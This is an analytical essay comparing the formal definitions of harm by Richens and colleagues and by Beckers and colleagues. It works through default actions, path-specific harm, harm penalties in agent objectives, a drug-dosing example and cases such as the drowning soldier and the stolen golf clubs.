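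According to Theorem 3, if the condition holds for the default and one other action, there is a possible change that makes maximizing expected utility needlessly harmful. The proof constructs an environment where both actions have uncertain outcomes and the same expected utility, and where how someone fares under one action is independent of how they would fare under the other. Some people would then do better under the default, so the other action has some expected harm. The default has none, because harm is measured against it. An agent that considers only expected utility is indifferent between the two actions and may choose the harmful one.

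Maximizing expected utility is needlessly harmful only when there is a tie, because another action can have at least as much expected utility as the best one only by equalling it. In the environment used for the proof, a rule to prefer the default in a tie would be enough to prevent the needless harm. That rule would not help with treatments 1 and 2, which tie with each other and both have higher expected utility than the default.

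Theorem 4 covers every factual objective and requires the condition to hold for the default and two other actions. To see how it works, suppose an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 leads an agent to choose treatment 1, as intended. Then suppose the treatments swap mechanisms in a second population, so that treatment 1 kills people with an allergy and treatment 2 merely fails to cure some patients. The survival rates are still 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either one, so every option gets the same score. The agent still chooses treatment 1, although that treatment now has an expected harm of 0.1 and treatment 2 has none. Changing the penalty does not help, because any objective based on these survival rates ranks the treatments the same way in both populations, and the same ranking cannot be right in both.

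### How far the theorems reach

Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives may seem safe in training but are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. The theorem shows that at least one such change is possible for each objective. It does not establish how likely the change is or how much harm would follow.

The theorem as stated also fails for an objective that rewards an agent only for taking the default action. Such an objective is factual, but it can never be needlessly harmful because the default action causes no harm. The proof excludes this case by restricting the agent's options, for example to two actions other than the default, but the restriction is missing from the theorem's statement. The exception has little practical use, since a doctor following such an objective would never treat anyone. The argument about exchanged mechanisms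 still applies to any objective that would favour giving patients one of the two treatments.

A more important limit is that an agent maximizing V needs a correct causal model of the new environment. An agent that knew only the survival rates could not tell that the treatments had exchanged mechanisms, so it could not calculate the harm. The theorem is therefore a reason to seek better causal knowledge, which adding a harm penalty to an agent's objective cannot replace. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is known, and that harm-averse agents would remain vulnerable to errors in it.

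### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

To see how harm aversion might affect a practical decision, Richens and colleagues apply it to choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take their model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combines the average results of five randomized trials. The trials measured symptoms on a 30-item scale. The largest estimated improvement over placebo was 10.4 points, at 19.3 mg a day.

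The model for a patient's improvement y on a daily dose a is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where f is a smooth curve that allows the effect to level off. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly around their estimated averages, and ε is random noise. The default is a dose of zero, and utility is the improvement in symptoms. Richens and colleagues assume that ε would be the same for a given patient with or without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison. A dose harms a patient only if the coefficients happen to make the drug's effect negative.

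With λ = 0, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 it falls to 17.3 mg. The paper also reports that an even lower dose, about 16.4 mg by its formula, can reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. Harm falls so steeply because the average effect hardly changes near its peak, while the spread of possible effects continues to grow with the dose. But even at 19.3 mg, the formula gives an expected harm of only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, so it takes a large λ to move the best dose.

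Even these small harms depend on a questionable use of the estimates. The variances that Richens and colleagues use for the coefficients, 0.03 and 0.10, measure Crippa and Orsini's uncertainty about the *average* response, not how much patients' responses differ. Richens and colleagues also treat the two coefficients as independent, although Crippa and Orsini estimate a negative covariance between them, and this makes the effect look much less certain than it is. At 20 mg, Crippa and Orsini's 95% interval for the average improvement runs from 7.5 to 13.3 points, so a negative average effect is extremely unlikely. Including the covariance removes almost all of the calculated harm. Patients may well respond very differently, but the model contains no estimate of how many would be better off without the drug. It also leaves out side effects, which are a major reason for using lower doses.

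The peak at 19.3 mg is not current evidence about dosing either. Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, analysed 12 trials of aripiprazole in adults and found that its effect levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, though other ways of fitting the curve put this point between 10 and 20 mg. The example shows how the method works and how a penalty for harm can change the choice of dose with little loss of benefit, but we can learn little about patients from its percentages.

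### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question, along with the causal model and the utilities, and give no general rule for choosing it. On their view, "Was the treatment harmful?" is as incomplete as "Was the treatment effective?" until we say what to compare the treatment with, though the situation often makes the comparison clear.

When Batman keeps his golf clubs, he does no harm because the natural default is not to give them to Robin. Richens and colleagues contrast this with a shop assistant who fails to hand over clubs that a customer has already paid for. In that case the default is to hand them over, so the assistant harms the customer.

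The same definition applies to doctors and bystanders, but their default actions can differ. Suppose that guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor forgets to treat the patient, who dies. The death shows that the patient could not recover without treatment, and treatment 1 would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm is 0.6. If a retired surgeon with no duty to the patient walks past and does nothing, the harm is zero, because doing nothing is the surgeon's default. A single default utility for both could not distinguish these cases. But the default actions depend on what each person owes the patient, so this definition, like Raz's, cannot use harm to explain why the doctor had a duty to act.

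The choice of default can also hide a harm. Suppose that guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it. If the default is whatever the guidelines recommend, the doctor has taken the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues think the default here should be no treatment, because we want to know what the drug itself did. The harm is then 0.5. They stress that the default is only a baseline, so a default action is not necessarily harmless or morally right. Both answers are correct on their view, but a court still has to decide which comparison matters.

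Some later applications have a more obvious baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns software that helps an expert classify something. The software can harm only when the expert would have been right without it. This is the comparison the family made in the case of the missed tumour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the idea to sequences of decisions, without a fixed default. It compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and counts harm to anyone who would have done better with that alternative.

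### Harm along chosen paths

The basic formula has the same problem with preemption as the counterfactual account. In the paper's version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Let A be 1 if Alice steals the clubs, E be 1 if Eve does, and B be 1 if Bob keeps them. The equations are E = ¬A and B = ¬(A ∨ E), and the default is that Alice does not steal the clubs.

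| | A | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice does not steal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice does not steal, and E does not respond | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bob loses his clubs in the second row too, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore add a path-specific version of the definition. We choose which causal connections carry the change from the actual action to the default. Along any other connection, a variable responds as if the agent had done what they actually did. If we don't choose the connection from A to E, Eve behaves as though Alice had robbed Bob, and so does nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, as in the third row, and the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues call this the *direct* harm of the theft. The *total* harm, with every connection included, is zero.

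The calculation is the same as when we held fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman. Under Halpern's definition, the heart attack is a cause if *any* suitable set of variables gives this result, whereas here someone has to choose the connections and defend the choice. The defence in this case is that we want to know what Alice did to Bob, apart from what she stopped Eve from doing.

Two more stories are meant to show why this choice is necessary. In one, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1. If she had not, Eve, a better thief, would have taken both dollars. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

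| | Theft | Shooting | Value for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice acts, so Eve does not | Bob has $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Alice does not act, so Eve does | Bob has nothing | Eve tortures Bob to death | 0 |
| Neither acts | Bob has $2 | Bob lives | 2 |

One causal model fits both stories, with the same equations and order of outcomes. In both, the total harm is zero, because Bob would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing. The direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1, because it leaves out Alice's effect on Eve. Yet most people would say the thief harms Bob, while Carlson, Johansson and Risberg judge that the shooter does not. No formula that uses only the equations, the events and these values can give both verdicts. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting.

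Their reason is that Alice shoots Bob because of what Eve would otherwise do to him, which makes the verdict depend on Alice's intentions. But if a hunter's stray bullet had killed Bob at the same moment, he would have escaped the same torture and lost the same chance of survival, so it is hard to see why he would have suffered more harm. As with Bradley's boulder, the intention seems relevant to blame rather than to harm.

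Richens and colleagues also make a more modest claim that avoids this difficulty. They say that direct and total harm are different kinds of harm, and that the shooting involves one but not the other. The same is then true of the theft, and the stories differ in which kind of harm matters morally. An agent could weigh the two kinds differently in its decisions, using a larger λ for direct harm. The definition by Beckers and colleagues gives a similar pair of answers without requiring a choice of paths. If the default utility is that of the best outcome, Alice harms Bob in both stories but strictly harms him in neither, just as the self-driving car harms its driver when it steers into the fence.

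## Cases on which the two formal definitions disagree

Richens and colleagues describe cases in which they think the definition by Beckers and colleagues attributes harm to the wrong event or misses a harm. Beckers and colleagues dispute those judgements, and argue that the definition by Richens and colleagues can fail to count an obvious harm because it relies on a default action.

### The drowning soldier

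A soldier is drowning in a river. His officer, who has a responsibility to help him if he can, is standing on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and D be 1 if the soldier dies. Richens and colleagues use these equations:

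- S₁ = R
- S₂ = ¬R
- D = ¬(R ∧ ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂), so the soldier lives only if the officer attempts a rescue and neither sharpshooter fires

| | R | S₁ | S₂ | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | Dies |
| Rescue attempt | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dies |
| Rescue attempt, S₁ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lives |
| Rescue attempt, S₁ and S₂ both held | 1 | 0 | 1 | Dies |

Richens and colleagues think the officer did no harm, because the second row shows that a rescue attempt would have been useless. Under their definition, the total harm is zero because the soldier dies in that row too. The direct harm, which leaves out the officer's effect on both sharpshooters, is zero because of the last row.

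Under Halpern's definition of causation, however, we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier then survives the rescue attempt in the third row, so the officer's inaction caused his death and H2 holds. H1 also holds, because the default utility must be higher than the utility of death for killing the soldier to count as harming him.

H3 exempts an event only if the alternative would have left the person worse off. Here the soldier would have died either way, so the officer's inaction is not exempt and is a strict harm.

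This result contradicts the claim by Richens and colleagues that strict harm is essentially their own measure. They argue that H3 implies H2 and involves no contingencies. That is correct when the alternative would have been better for the person. In a tie, H3 holds but H2 may not, and whether H2 holds can depend entirely on what we hold fixed. The officer has only two possible actions, and the measure from Richens and colleagues is zero whichever is the default, yet the case meets all three clauses of strict harm. Beckers and colleagues already allowed ties in the 2022 version of their paper, so this is not a later change in wording. If the alternative had to be strictly better, the officer's action would not be a strict harm, but neither would Batman's heart attack.

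The equations also have a flaw that affects both definitions. Richens and colleagues say that the second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier. But if we set S₂ to 0 and leave the officer on the bank, D is still 1, because the soldier drowns. In this model, the shot is not an actual cause of his death and the total and direct harm of firing it are both zero, so neither definition counts the fatal shot as harmful.

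To repair the model, we can separate the two ways of dying, as we did for the heart attack and the cannonball. Let K be 1 if a bullet kills the soldier and V be 1 if he drowns:

- K = S₁ ∨ S₂
- V = ¬R ∧ ¬K
- D = K ∨ V

If we hold fixed that the soldier did not drown, he would have lived without the second sharpshooter's shot, so the shot strictly harms him. The officer's inaction still strictly harms him, so the repair does not answer the objection. But a rescue attempt would now also have been a strict harm, because if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire and that the soldier did not drown, he would have lived without the attempt. Like the parent choosing between two children, the officer does strict harm whatever he chooses, so the verdict is a weak basis for complaining about either choice.

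Beckers and colleagues treat the case as a more complicated version of the one about the officer with a loyal soldier and a spy, and set it aside for the same reason. But their definition still gives the verdict. A ranking of what is normal might exclude the third row, in which a sharpshooter sees the rescue he has been waiting for and does not shoot, but under that ranking Batman's heart attack would still have to count as a cause.

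### The robber who fears golf clubs

Suppose Batman again decides not to give Robin his golf clubs, and has no obligation to give them. Neither of them knows that Eve plans to rob Robin and would not dare to if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. Richens and colleagues think Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin, as in the original story.

Under their definition, Batman's default action is to keep the clubs, so he does no harm, while Eve's is not to rob anyone, so she does harm. The definition by Beckers and colleagues cannot distinguish the two cases, just as it could not distinguish the forgetful doctor from the visiting surgeon. A default utility high enough to make Eve's robbery harmful also puts Robin below the default when we assess Batman's decision, and Robin would have been better off with the clubs. All three clauses therefore hold, and the definition counts Batman's decision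 as harm. We do not need to hold anything fixed to get this result, so the objection does not depend on Halpern's contingencies.

Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harms Robin. They use the same default as in the original story, which is that Robin has no clubs and nobody robs him. He ends up at that default in the original story but below it here. They argue that causing someone to lack golf clubs is very different from causing a robbery, and that the verdict does not imply that Batman is to blame.

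The verdict is hard to accept because it also applies to many other people. Eve would also have been put off if a neighbour had walked home with Robin, or if a friend who thought of inviting him to dinner had done so. If the model includes these possible actions, the neighbour and the friend each strictly harmed Robin. We can leave them out of the model, but the definition contains no rule for deciding whom to leave out.

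Still, the verdict on Batman is less strange than it first appears. Suppose he had sent the clubs, and a snowstorm delayed the delivery van until after the robbery. It seems reasonable to say that the storm harmed Robin, and both definitions give this result if we compare the storm with ordinary weather. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin as the storm. Richens and colleagues can treat the two differently only by giving Batman's decision a different kind of baseline, and their reason is that Batman owes Robin nothing.

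### A theft that someone makes good

Alice hacks into Bob's credit card and steals from him. His colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him the amount Alice stole. Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob, that Eve benefited him, and that the benefit should not cancel the harm.

Let T be the amount Alice steals, here $50, and let E be the amount Eve gives, so that E = T. Bob ends up with 1 − T + E dollars.

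| | T | E | Bob's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 | 50 | $1 |
| No theft | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| No theft, E held at 50 | 0 | 50 | $51 |

In the third row Bob keeps Eve's gift and loses nothing, so the theft caused him to have $1 rather than $51, and H2 holds. H3 holds because the first two rows tie. But H1 fails, because Bob does not end up with less than the obvious default, the $1 he started with. By this definition, then, the theft did not harm him. Nothing else that happened to him can have harmed him either, because H1 depends only on how much he ends up with and therefore fails for every event.

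Any default above $1 would make the theft harmful, but it is hard to see why Bob should expect to have more than he started with. Richens and colleagues add that the default would have to be at least $51 for the harm to equal the full $50. If Alice had stolen more, the default would have to be higher still, although it should not depend on how much she decides to take.

Their basic formula assigns no harm to the theft either, since Bob has $1 in the second row too. They rely on the direct harm, which leaves out the theft's effect on Eve and compares the first row with the third. This gives the $50 they want, but in the third row Eve repays Bob for a theft that never took place.

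Beckers and colleagues reply that calling the theft harmful despite the repayment makes sense only if harm is a moral notion close to blame. There is some support for this reading, since Richens and colleagues want to measure the harm partly so that we can punish Alice in proportion to it. But the judgment does not depend on blame. When hail wrecks a car and an insurer pays for a new one, it is natural to think that the hail harmed the owner and the payment made up for it, though nobody is to blame for the hail.

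How Bob fares in the meantime seems to matter more. If the money comes back before he notices it is gone, his life goes no differently, and he was plausibly wronged but not harmed. If he can't pay his rent for a week, that week is worse for him, but an outcome that records only his final balance of $1 leaves it out. If we include the week in the outcome, Bob is below a default of having $1 and no such trouble. The theft then counts as harmful, though the harm is now the bad week rather than the $50.

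That solution does not help when a later benefit outweighs the loss. Richens and colleagues compare the default utility to the level below which non-comparative accounts count a state as bad. Those accounts imply that a thief who takes half of a $10 million lottery prize does not harm the winner. Beckers and colleagues can set the default at $10 million, because the winner was entitled to keep the prize. But suppose a thief empties someone's savings account and she then wins the lottery. If the default is what she had before the theft, she ends up far above it, so their definition implies that the theft did not harm her.

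### An allergic reaction to the standard treatment

Beckers and colleagues use an ordinary medical case to argue against using a default action. A doctor prescribes the standard, very reliable medicine for a condition. The medicine clearly harms the patient, who turns out to have a rare allergy and has a reaction far worse than the original illness.

If the default action is to prescribe the standard medicine, the formula gives zero. The doctor's action a is then the default ā, so the outcome under ā would have been the actual outcome y. Only y has nonzero probability in the sum, and it contributes max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(a, x, y)} = 0. The formula gives zero for the same reason whenever the action taken is the default, however bad the outcome.

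Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, we can set the default utility at the patient's health before taking the medicine. The patient ends up below this default and would have been better off without the prescription, so the medicine strictly harms them. The default can be a level of health that no standard action guarantees.

Richens and colleagues answer that an action is trivially harmless compared with itself, just as any treatment has an average effect of zero when it is also the baseline. They would use giving no treatment as the default, as with the patient allergic to treatment 2. They also deny that their definition makes morally preferable actions harmless. For example, giving treatment 2 may be right if it is the only one available, but it still has some expected harm.

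This answers the objection to the formula, but Beckers and colleagues then ask what makes an action a legitimate default. If any action will do, they see little purpose in calling it a default. Richens and colleagues say that the context of a question usually implies a baseline. Beckers and colleagues take this to suggest that each context has a single correct default after all. That would be a problem in the case of the allergic patient. A lawyer asking whether the doctor was negligent compares the prescription with standard practice, while a drug regulator compares the medicine with a placebo, and both could use the word "harm" about the same prescription.

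### Is harm morally neutral?

Beckers and colleagues think that several of these objections confuse harm with blame. On their view, the judgment that an event harmed someone is morally neutral, as when we say that a forest fire harmed people. So either judgments about harmful actions are neutral too, or we need separate definitions of harm for actions and natural events.

Harm can be morally important even if its definition is neutral in this sense. Rabenberg notes that Matthew Hanser and Seana Shiffrin take harm's moral importance for granted. We can define death without moral terms, for example, and it still matters a great deal whether someone causes it.

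For Richens and colleagues, moral judgments enter through the choice of default action. They explicitly say that Batman's default is to keep the clubs because he has no ethical obligation to give them away. If Batman had known about Eve, many people would think he should have lent Robin a club for the walk home. If the default changes accordingly, Batman harms Robin when he knows about Eve but not when he doesn't, although the robbery is the same. Knowledge normally affects how much someone is to blame, so this supports the charge of confusion.

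Richens and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to attribute harm to an agent who caused it directly than to one who caused it as a side effect. They take this to support counting harm along particular paths. The finding may equally be about blame, which Bradley and Hanna suspect influences such judgments.

Applying the definition by Beckers and colleagues is not entirely neutral either, since they set Robin's default by asking what he is entitled to expect. But what he is entitled to does not depend on who or what causes his loss. If Robin is entitled not to lose his wallet, losing it puts him below the default, whether the cause is Eve, a flood or his own carelessness.

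### Baselines for actions and for outcomes

A baseline for the outcome therefore treats every cause of a bad outcome alike. This helps with fires and floods, but it is a problem when one person commits a robbery and another merely fails to prevent it. Beckers and colleagues could use a separate default utility for each event instead of one for each context, so that Batman's decision would have a lower default than Eve's robbery. But to choose the two defaults, we would have to decide what Batman and Eve each owed Robin, which is the judgment that Richens and colleagues build into the default action.

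The two groups also differ over which alternatives an action should be compared with. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any available action, so treatment 1 strictly harms this patient if the default utility is that of survival. Richens and colleagues object that doctors do not normally use the word "harm" this way. When one drug works less well than another for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, and they call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. This fairly describes how trials report harms. Richens and colleagues agree, however, that a comparison with the best available action might be appropriate if the doctor knew the patient was resistant to treatment 1 and still chose it.

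Beckers and colleagues think the idea of a default action is also hard to extend to natural events. The default usually seems easy to choose. For an earthquake, for example, the natural alternative is no earthquake. The choice is harder for something like the weather, which always takes some form. To say how much a dry summer harmed a farmer, we have to choose an amount of rain to compare it with, and average rainfall is only one possibility.

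### One definition or a family of questions

Richens and colleagues define a *harm query* as a question about harm that specifies a default action and, if necessary, which paths count. In each of the four disputed cases, one harm query gives the same answer as the definition by Beckers and colleagues, and another gives the opposite answer.

| Case | Beckers and colleagues | A query that agrees | A query that disagrees |
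|---|---|---|---|
| The officer attempts no rescue | Strict harm | Leave out only his effect on the first sharpshooter | Total harm |
| Batman keeps the clubs and Eve robs Robin | Strict harm | Default of giving the clubs | Default of keeping them |
| Eve repays what Alice stole | No harm | Total harm | Direct harm |
| The standard medicine causes a reaction | Strict harm | Default of no treatment | Default of the standard medicine |

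Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the original question unanswered, because Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an agent's actions caused harm, and their answer depends on two further choices. But the definition Beckers and colleagues propose also requires a default utility, and they do not expect there to be a unique correct model. Both definitions therefore leave some questions to the user. Unlike Beckers and colleagues, Richens and colleagues state the baseline as part of the question, where a reader can see it.

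More recent work on measuring harm often does the same. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls its measure "action-relative harm". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) classifies the definition by Beckers and colleagues as a causal account, in contrast to counterfactual accounts. Yet the paper's own formula for causal harm also uses a baseline decision. In situations where the baseline led to a harmless outcome, the formula evaluates what another decision would have led to. It holds nothing else fixed, so it could not count Batman's heart attack as a harm.

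Philosophers also disagree about causation itself. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), some favour pluralism about actual causation over the search for a single definition. If they are right, a definition of harm based on one notion of causation would answer only one of several legitimate questions.

### How much freedom the modeller has

The choice of paths worries Beckers and colleagues more, because it gives a modeller a large extra degree of freedom to tailor the result. They want a principled way of choosing. In the original model of the drowning soldier, the officer's decision directly affects the first sharpshooter, the second sharpshooter and the soldier. We can include or leave out each connection, which gives 2³ = 8 possible queries. Only the query that leaves out the first sharpshooter's response and includes the other two connections yields any harm.

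Beckers and colleagues do not have to choose which paths to count, because their definition needs only one suitable set of variables to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues describe this as roughly like calculating the harm for every set of paths and taking the largest result. A modeller therefore cannot hide a harm by picking convenient paths, but a single odd combination out of eight is enough to establish harm.

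Leaving out a path is sometimes justified. Richens and colleagues imagine a badly designed trial in which the untreated patients receive additional care. To measure the drug's benefit, we should leave out the effect of treatment on the amount of care, because that effect comes from the trial's design. Ignoring one sharpshooter and not the other is much harder to justify.

Beckers and colleagues remove the freedom to choose paths, but the verdict can still depend on the choice of variables. Suppose we leave S₁ out of the repaired model of the drowning soldier and write K = R ∨ S₂, so that a rescue attempt gets the soldier shot. The predictions are the same, but we can no longer hold the first sharpshooter's inaction fixed. The soldier therefore dies whenever the officer attempts a rescue, and the officer's inaction is harmless. The second sharpshooter's shot still strictly harms the soldier.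 Most people would want these verdicts, but we got them by leaving out a sharpshooter who was present. A rule against logically related variables would not help us choose between the two models, since both satisfy it.

Once we fix the default action and the utilities, total harm depends only on what would have happened under that action, which is the same whether or not the model has a separate variable for the first sharpshooter. Direct harm depends more on which variables the model includes, because we can leave out a connection only if the model contains the variables it joins.

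A default action is also easier to abuse than a default utility. A hospital's lawyer can clear a doctor by making the doctor's own action the default, without changing how we judge anyone else. With a default utility, the lawyer would have to argue that the patient's utility was not below the default even after the allergic reaction. Few hospitals would want to defend a default that low, because it would mean that nobody else could have harmed the patient either, including a manufacturer that had contaminated the medicine or a pharmacist who had ignored a warning about the allergy.

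## How much harm, under uncertainty and across many people

A regulator has to know whether an action caused harm, but also how large the harm is, how to allow for uncertainty, and how to combine harms to different people. Richens and colleagues built amounts and probabilities into their formula from the start. Beckers and colleagues add them to their own definition in *Quantifying Harm*, which they expanded in 2026.

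### The amount of harm in one case

Suppose that X = x rather than X = x′ caused outcome o rather than o′. With d as the default utility, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

To measure harm, we take the default utility or the utility of the contrasting outcome, whichever is lower, and subtract the person's actual utility, counting a negative result as 0. We repeat this for every alternative and contrasting outcome that the definition of causation allows. The amount of harm is the largest result, or 0 if the definition allows none.

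The amount is positive exactly when H1 and H2 hold. For Bob, whose car steered into the fence, it is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. The amount does not depend on H3, but we can get an amount of strict harm by setting it to 0 whenever H3 fails, as it does for Bob.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the formula with Alice, who has a $100 restaurant bill and can tip only in cash. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default utility is 0.2, which corresponds to the customary 20% tip.

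| Cash Alice has | Her tip | Waiter's utility | Best he could have had | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| $5 | $1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $30 | $5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| $30 | $20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $30 | $30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

A $5 tip harms the waiter if Alice has $30, but not if she has only $5. With $30, she minimises harm by tipping $20 or more, but maximises the waiter's utility only by giving him everything. Minimising harm therefore lets her keep $10 without having to show that she needs it more than he does.

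*Counterfactual harm* misplaces a bracket when it quotes the formula as max{0, min(d, u(o′) − u(o))}, which caps the difference in utility instead of the contrasting utility. A proof in *Quantifying Harm* contains the same mistake. Under this version, a $20 tip from Alice's $30 would do 0.1 of harm, even though it already gives the waiter the default utility.

### Why the two treatments get different figures

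If we don't know the context, we can multiply the harm in each possible context by its probability and add the results. For the two treatments with the same survival rate, this gives 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2, instead of 0% and 10% under the default-action definition. Grouping the patients by the three hidden factors shows where the difference comes from.

| Patients | Share | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
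|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 0.40 | Live | Live | Live |
| Robust, allergic | 0.10 | Live | Live | Die |
| Not robust, resistant or allergic | 0.24 | Die | Live | Live |
| Allergic only | 0.06 | Die | Live | Die |
| Resistant only | 0.16 | Die | Die | Live |
| Resistant and allergic, not robust | 0.04 | Die | Die | Die |

Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of being cured, so each death that a treatment causes counts as 1. After treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Of these, 80% are not allergic and would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. According to Beckers and colleagues, treatment 1 does not harm the rest, because nothing we could hold fixed would save them.

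Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, or 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.20 of all patients. This includes the patients in the last row, whom the drug kills before the disease can. As with Batman and the cannonball, we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them, so their deaths count as harm.

Without these preempted deaths, both treatments would harm 16% of patients. Treatment 1 ranks as less harmful only because the 4% in the last row count against treatment 2 but not treatment 1.

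That asymmetry depends on details of the causal model that Beckers and colleagues do not specify. Suppose treatment 2 attacks the disease in everyone but also sets off a fatal reaction in allergic patients. A patient in the last row who received treatment 1 and died of the disease had no allergic reaction. If we hold the absence of a reaction fixed and switch to treatment 2, the patient is cured. Treatment 1 therefore caused this death too, its harm rises to 20%, and the difference between the treatments disappears. To keep the figure at 16%, we have to assume that treatment 2 would not have cured allergic patients even without the reaction, or leave the reaction out of the model.

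If harm is judged by comparison with every available action, a doctor who treats nobody harms 46% of patients, namely everyone who dies untreated except the 4% whom neither treatment would save. This avoids the objection that Beckers and colleagues raised against using no treatment as the default. But treatment 1 would harm nobody if treatment 2 did not exist, so inventing treatment 2 makes treatment 1 harmful to 16% of patients without changing its effects on them.

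### Harm, benefit and a risky operation

In another of their examples, a doctor can either prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) or operate. The operation kills the patient (utility 0) with probability p < 0.5 and otherwise cures them (utility 1), so operating has the higher expected utility.

If the default is full health, Beckers and colleagues put the expected harm at 0.5 for the medication and p for the operation, but their formula gives 0.5(1 − p) and 0.5p. Medication does no harm if the operation would have killed the patient, and a patient who dies in surgery would have had a utility of only 0.5 with medication. The operation does less expected harm on either calculation.

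Now suppose the patient has lived with the medication for years, and the default is 0.5. The medication then does no harm, while the operation has an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and colleagues like this result because it captures the idea that one should not gamble when a good enough outcome is guaranteed. But minimising harm still favours the medication when p is one in a million, and few patients would refuse a nearly certain cure to avoid so small a risk. An agent that only minimises harm gives no weight to improvements above the default.

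To include such improvements, Beckers and colleagues replace the default utility with an interval. Outcomes below its lower end can be harms, outcomes above its upper end can be benefits, and outcomes in between are neither. If guests at a child's birthday party normally spend $15 to $20 on a present, a $17 present neither harms nor benefits the child. Benefit is defined like harm but with the upper end, so the benefit relative to an alternative is u(o) minus the higher of the upper end and u(o′). If a present's utility is its price, a $30 present instead of none is a benefit of 30 − 20 = 10.

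If both ends of the interval are 0.5, the operation has an expected benefit of 0.5(1 − p) and an expected harm of 0.5p. When p is one in a million, the expected benefit is about a million times the expected harm. Beckers and colleagues do not say how much benefit is enough to justify a harm.

For Richens and colleagues, benefit minus harm always equals the gain in utility over the default action, but that is not true here. Barney's first pill brings him closer to health but leaves him below a default of full health, so it does not benefit him. In the two-treatment example, the default is a cure and nobody can end up better than cured, so neither treatment benefits anyone. The lives they save appear only as part of the 46% harm of not treating. This is enough for choosing between treatments, but it is strange to say that a doctor who saves someone's life has not benefited them.

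### Adding up harm to different people

The simplest way to measure harm to a population is to add up the expected harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues argue that, with suitable defaults, this improves on maximising total utility. In their example, a healthy man named Billy walks past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. Killing him would save all five. They say that if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

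But a patient who dies is worse off than in their current state of health, and would have lived if the hospital had taken Billy's organs. So under the stated default, leaving Billy alone harms five people. To protect him, we have to set the patients' default at dying of their illness and Billy's at staying alive. That is reasonable if the patients have no claim to his organs, but then the argument for sparing him depends mainly on who is entitled to what.

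A sum also ignores how harm is distributed. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, with the victims selected at random under one policy and all drawn from a poor minority of 2,000 under the other. The total harm is 1,000 units in both cases, but most people would judge the policies very differently. The same problem arises when we compare a certain unit of harm to one particular person in a group of 100 with a lottery that gives each member a 1% chance of suffering it. The expected harm is one unit either way, yet singling out one victim seems worse.

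Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research for this last intuition. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, examined why people seem willing to spend more to save identified victims than to save the same number of unidentified ones. According to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, they found strong support for only one of four explanations, that people respond to the share of a reference group that is at risk. An identified victim is in effect a group of one, so the whole group is at risk.

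Later evidence for the effect is mixed at best. FORRT's database of replications lists two failures from 2024. According to its entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known study of donations and found no support for the effect. According to its entry for *The "identified victim" effect*, Majumder and colleagues found that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. Giving to charity differs from judging a harmful policy, though, and one can object on grounds of fairness to singling out a victim, whatever donors do.

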